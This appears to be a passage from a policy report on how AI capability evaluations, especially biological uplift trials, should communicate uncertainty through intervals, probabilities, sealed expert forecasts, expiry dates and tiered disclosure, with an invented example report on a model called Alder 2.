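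### Intervals beside the headline number

Reporting a confidence interval makes readers less likely to mistake a lucky score for a precise one. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network of government evaluators, recommends one for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%.

If one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87, the second isn't clearly better. If two equally good models each answered a separate set of 100 questions, their scores would differ by four or more points nearly half the time. Evaluators would need about 1,250 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 83% and 87%.

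Confidence intervals are easy to calculate, but they usually cover only random variation in the choice of questions. They don't account for leaked answers, broken graders or weak elicitation. A test with 10,000 questions could have a very narrow interval and still be badly wrong, so a report should also list the sources of error that its interval leaves out.

### Probabilities in place of pass or fail

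When a developer announces only whether a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders can't tell a close call from a clear one. Probabilities reveal much more of the evidence, as the models of herding showed. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses probabilities to work out what a capability threshold would mean for the risk of an attack.

He considered an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. His model combines the number of people with relevant training, the share who could make a virus, the share who could carry out the rest of the plan, the share who would try, the chance that the virus spreads, and the number of deaths. He estimated each of these with and without two future AI abilities: raising the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by ten percentage points, and helping them write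 an attack plan that national security experts rate as satisfactory.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The table shows medians, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| | Righetti | The 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of such an epidemic, at baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| The same chance if AI has both abilities and nobody adds safeguards | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
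| Expected deaths per year, at baseline | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Expected deaths per year if AI has both abilities and nobody adds safeguards | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

A reader learns far more from these estimates than from a label such as "High". The two AI abilities would make an epidemic about six or seven times as likely, but its probability is uncertain by a much larger factor. Righetti also published the individual estimates. Some reviewers' ranges didn't overlap at all, which can't be seen from the medians.

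The similarity between Righetti's medians and the reviewers' is weak confirmation, because the reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning before giving their own numbers and could revise them after seeing a summary of everyone's answers. Righetti acknowledges that knowing his reasoning can help people give better-informed estimates but may also anchor them. He contrasts his review with the Forecasting Research Institute's larger survey, in which people answered without seeing his estimates.

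A threshold stated as a number can also make an apparently inconclusive result more useful. In the laboratory trial with novices, slightly fewer people finished the core tasks with AI than without it, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The trial couldn't rule out that AI doubled the success rate, but it gave fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models added less than 10 points. The comparison with Righetti's threshold is only rough, because he specified a different virus, graduates, and three months, while the trial used mostly undergraduates and lasted eight weeks.

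The main drawback of giving probabilities is false precision. Somebody will quote "1% a year" without the range, and Righetti's figures depend heavily on guesses about how many people would attempt an attack. But a developer that publishes only a label has to make similar guesses, and nobody can see or correct them.

### Open explanations and an expiry date

An early result can end research because people forget that it had several possible explanations. Evaluators could reduce this risk by listing the explanations they haven't ruled out and naming a test that would distinguish them. After the novice trial, for instance, they could have proposed checking whether participants had chosen workable materials before attributing failures to poor manual skill.

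Intelligence agencies teach a similar method, called analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. In 2018 David Mandel and two colleagues compared analysts who had just learned the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. By contrast, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts cut the average error by 61%.

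So there is little reason to expect that listing explanations will improve the evaluators' own judgement. The list might still help other researchers decide what to test next, though the experiment didn't examine this. Writing the list takes perhaps an hour, but a long list of unlikely explanations could make a solid result look doubtful. Giving each explanation a rough probability would help prevent this.

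People keep citing evaluation results after better models appear. An expiry date marks when readers should stop assuming that a result describes current models, though a trial of a 2025 model remains evidence about that model. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model's horizon will be about three times as long after six months.

STREAM similarly recommends that developers predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. If anyone can download the model, developers should also look one to two years ahead, because users can keep modifying it. Any fixed expiry date for a result is somewhat arbitrary, and readers may assume they can rely on the result until then. It therefore seems better to set a date and also say that the release of a stronger model would make the conclusion out of date sooner.

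### One invented result, reported twice

Suppose a developer tests an imaginary model, Alder 2, on 80 novices. It might publish this:

> Alder 2 did not significantly improve novices' ability to fix a failed laboratory experiment. We conclude that it has not reached our biology threshold.

It could instead publish this:

> Twelve of 40 novices using Alder 2 fixed a failed laboratory experiment, compared with 8 of 40 who had only the internet. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from 9 points worse to 28 points better. Before the trial, we set our threshold at 15 points. We think there is a 30% chance that Alder 2's true effect exceeds it. Three outside reviewers, who answered separately before seeing our estimate, said 15%, 35% and 50%. We don't know whether the model's advice was of little use or the novices used it badly. A trial in which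 novices first practise with the model for ten hours would help to settle this, and we paid a university team to run one before we saw our results. We used the same tasks to test Alder 1, so the two results may share errors. Our interval doesn't account for the possibility that these tasks are easier than real laboratory work. This result covers Alder 2 as we released it in January 2027. We will repeat the trial or withdraw our conclusion by July, or sooner if we release a stronger model. Qualified researchers can apply to see the notebooks and conversations.

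Both versions are accurate, but most readers of the short one would probably think that Alder 2 adds almost nothing. In the trial, 50% more people succeeded with Alder 2 than without it, but the trial was too small to show whether that was luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 30%, the developer would need about 290 people in each group.

People who summarise the longer version will leave parts of it out, so the numbers of successes come first. A journalist who quotes only the opening sentence will still give readers the size of the trial and both results.

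### What readers take in

Evaluators sometimes worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using five experiments with 5,780 people. In one experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

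| Average rating out of 7 | Estimate only | With a numerical range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The verbal caveat reduced both kinds of trust, while the range had no significant effect on either. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, they found that a range slightly reduced trust in the number, but a verbal caveat reduced it between three and four times as much. People's views on migration made little difference to how they reacted to migration statistics.

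The BBC let the researchers repeat the test on its news website. Some readers of a real article read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, those who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain but trusted it about as much.

This is reassuring for evaluators who want to keep their reputation, but less so for anyone who wants readers to form accurate beliefs. In another experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, and people's sense of how uncertain it was didn't change significantly. Readers may not have known what counts as a wide range for unemployment. If readers of AI evaluations react the same way, they will notice that a result is uncertain but not how uncertain. A range that stretches from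 a large harm to a large benefit might affect them no more than a narrow one.

Evaluators could explain what the ends of the range would mean. "AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by two and a half" is probably easier to interpret than "0.24 to 2.62". Calling the figures "estimated" is not enough, since in these experiments people who saw that word considered the figures no less certain than people who didn't.

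Words for probabilities cause a similar problem. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses terms with fixed meanings, such as "very likely" for a probability above 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people in 24 countries what these terms meant in the panel's own sentences. Budescu told an IPCC (2016) meeting on communication that their answers were much closer to 50% than the panel intended. Participants who saw the numbers next to the terms in each sentence interpreted the terms more accurately, and distinguished between them better, than those who had a table of definitions to consult.

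According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people interpreted the climate panel's probability terms as intended. This rose to 40% when they saw the numbers, so most people still misread the terms. Developers who describe uplift as "material" or "meaningful" give readers even less help, because they often don't define these words. Adding a number would be an easy way to reduce misreading, though it wouldn't eliminate it.

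### Forecasts, speaking order and rival teams

Clearer reports don't stop experts from moving towards the same published number. To preserve what experts knew, an evaluator can ask them to predict a result before its release, keep their predictions sealed, and publish them with the result. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the novice trial, which is the main reason we know how the trial changed beliefs.

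Sealed forecasts also let officials avoid counting the report several times. An official who has the experts' original forecasts can weigh them separately from the report, instead of averaging revised estimates that all reflect it.

Righetti paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400, for a total of $8,000. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, so a forecast panel would add very little to the cost of a large trial. A panel would be relatively expensive for a routine benchmark, and even a week's delay could be harmful if the result is an urgent security warning.

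The order in which people speak also matters. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) gives an example in which each person's evidence is right two thirds of the time, except in rare cases when it is certain. If everyone sees all the earlier choices, they follow the first person, and a wrong herd forms a third of the time. If the second person can't see the first person's choice, the rate of wrong herds falls to 7/27, or 26%. The second person loses almost no accuracy, because the first person's choice was no better than her own evidence. If the first four people answer separately and the fifth sees all their answers, the rate falls to 21%.

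A committee that wants this benefit could let its least prominent members speak first, as the ancient Hebrew high court did. Asking everyone to write down an estimate before the discussion seems better, since nobody has to decide who is least prominent and no early speaker influences the rest. But nobody appears to have tested either practice with people who judge AI evaluations. Both would do little good if the members had all already read the same system card.

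To keep an early result from ending research, a funder can commit money to a rival team before anyone knows what the first team will find. In the earlier example, nine teams all relied on an institute's result that was right 75% of the time. If a funder had already paid for two more tests, each costing $10,000 and right 80% of the time, the majority verdict of the three would be right 88% of the time. The improvement would cost $20,000 and be worth $117,000 to the nine teams.

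Second trials in biology cost far more than this, and some would be unnecessary. A funder could save money by cancelling the second trial if the first result is clear enough, for example if its interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold. The funder would need to set this rule before the first result appears, when nobody knows whether it will be welcome.

### Access to records, and hazardous details

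Independent researchers can correct a misleading conclusion only if they can examine the records behind it. A reanalysis of the notebooks and conversations from the novice trial found a misleading figure in the original paper. Sharing such records takes staff time and requires participants' consent, and some records could help an attacker.

This last problem is the most serious objection to openness in biology and cyber security. A full account of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, is also a set of instructions for using it. The AAIMES Network therefore recommends different versions of a report for different readers. The public would get enough to understand the result, governments and vetted organisations would get more sensitive information, and the developer would get details of the weaknesses it needs to fix. Evaluators who can't share their questions can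 still describe how they wrote and checked them.

STREAM has a similar rule. Developers lose no points for leaving out hazardous details if they show those details to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them in the report. They can also black out the dangerous parts of a sample question and still show readers how difficult it is.

These are sensible compromises, but a reader who sees only the independent party's approval must again rely on a verdict without seeing the evidence, as with METR's redacted report on Anthropic. The independent party could reduce this problem, without helping an attacker, by describing what it saw, how long it had, and what would have changed its mind.

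Publishing a test's questions can also ruin the test, because developers may train later models on them. The AAIMES Network suggests that evaluators withhold a large share of the questions. Withholding them makes current scores harder for outsiders to check, but it may be the only way to get meaningful scores from next year's models.

### Current duties and commitments

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets or details that threaten security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't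 require intervals, sample sizes or rival explanations, so the two-sentence report on Alder 2 might well satisfy its rules about results.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is closer to the practices described here. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models. They must justify accepting the model's risks and describe foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, which works much like an expiry date. The main reader is a regulator, though, and the public may get only a summary.

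In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included testing their models for dangerous capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was still no widely used standard for documenting such tests, so a company could run them and tell the public very little.

### Caveats as an excuse for delay

Making uncertainty more visible also makes it easier to contest an unwelcome result. A company that doesn't want to add safeguards can point to every uncertainty in an alarming result and ask for another study, and opponents of a new model can do the same with a reassuring result.

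The best defence is to decide in advance how likely a danger has to be before the developer acts. Suppose that leaving out a needed safeguard would be ten times as bad as adding an unneeded one. The developer should then add the safeguard whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the invented report, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that Alder 2 exceeds the threshold, so it should add the safeguard now, even though the result is "not significant". Further research could later show that the safeguard is unnecessary, but the developer has no reason to wait for it.

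People can still disagree about the factor of ten, but that disagreement is about downsides and values, and it is more useful than arguing about whether the evidence counts as proof.

### How much a planner can achieve

A theorem that Brandl and colleagues published in February 2026 seems to suggest that managing the flow of information is unlikely to succeed. They imagine an endless line of people who each choose between two answers. Each person has private evidence, which is occasionally very strong. A planner decides what to tell each person about earlier choices and can also pay people to choose a particular answer.

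They call learning efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices over the whole line is finite. They prove that if very strong private evidence is too rare for learning to be efficient without help, no combination of disclosure rules and payments can make it efficient on a finite budget.

Someone who learns exactly what others chose will probably be right, but she will mostly ignore her own evidence, so her choice reveals little about it. If the planner doesn't tell her what others chose, her choice reveals more, but she is more likely to be wrong. Paying people to go against the crowd encourages them to use their own evidence. But when someone turns down the money and follows the crowd anyway, the crowd looks even more convincing, and the planner has to offer the next person more.

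The theorem sets a demanding standard for efficient learning. Suppose the hundredth person in line has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and so on. Learning would count as inefficient because the total number of mistakes grows without limit, even though only about 14 of the first million people would be wrong. Brandl and colleagues also stress that limiting disclosure can still improve results, as it did when the second person couldn't see the first person's choice.

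The theorem also applies only where people reveal only which of two answers they chose. If everyone could see all the private evidence, learning would be efficient. Brandl and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it is also efficient when people can choose from a continuous range of answers. They leave open the case where the planner pays people to reveal their evidence directly, but expect this to ease the problem. An institute with a limited budget would therefore probably do better to pay for experts' data and reasoned probabilities than to control who hears which verdict.
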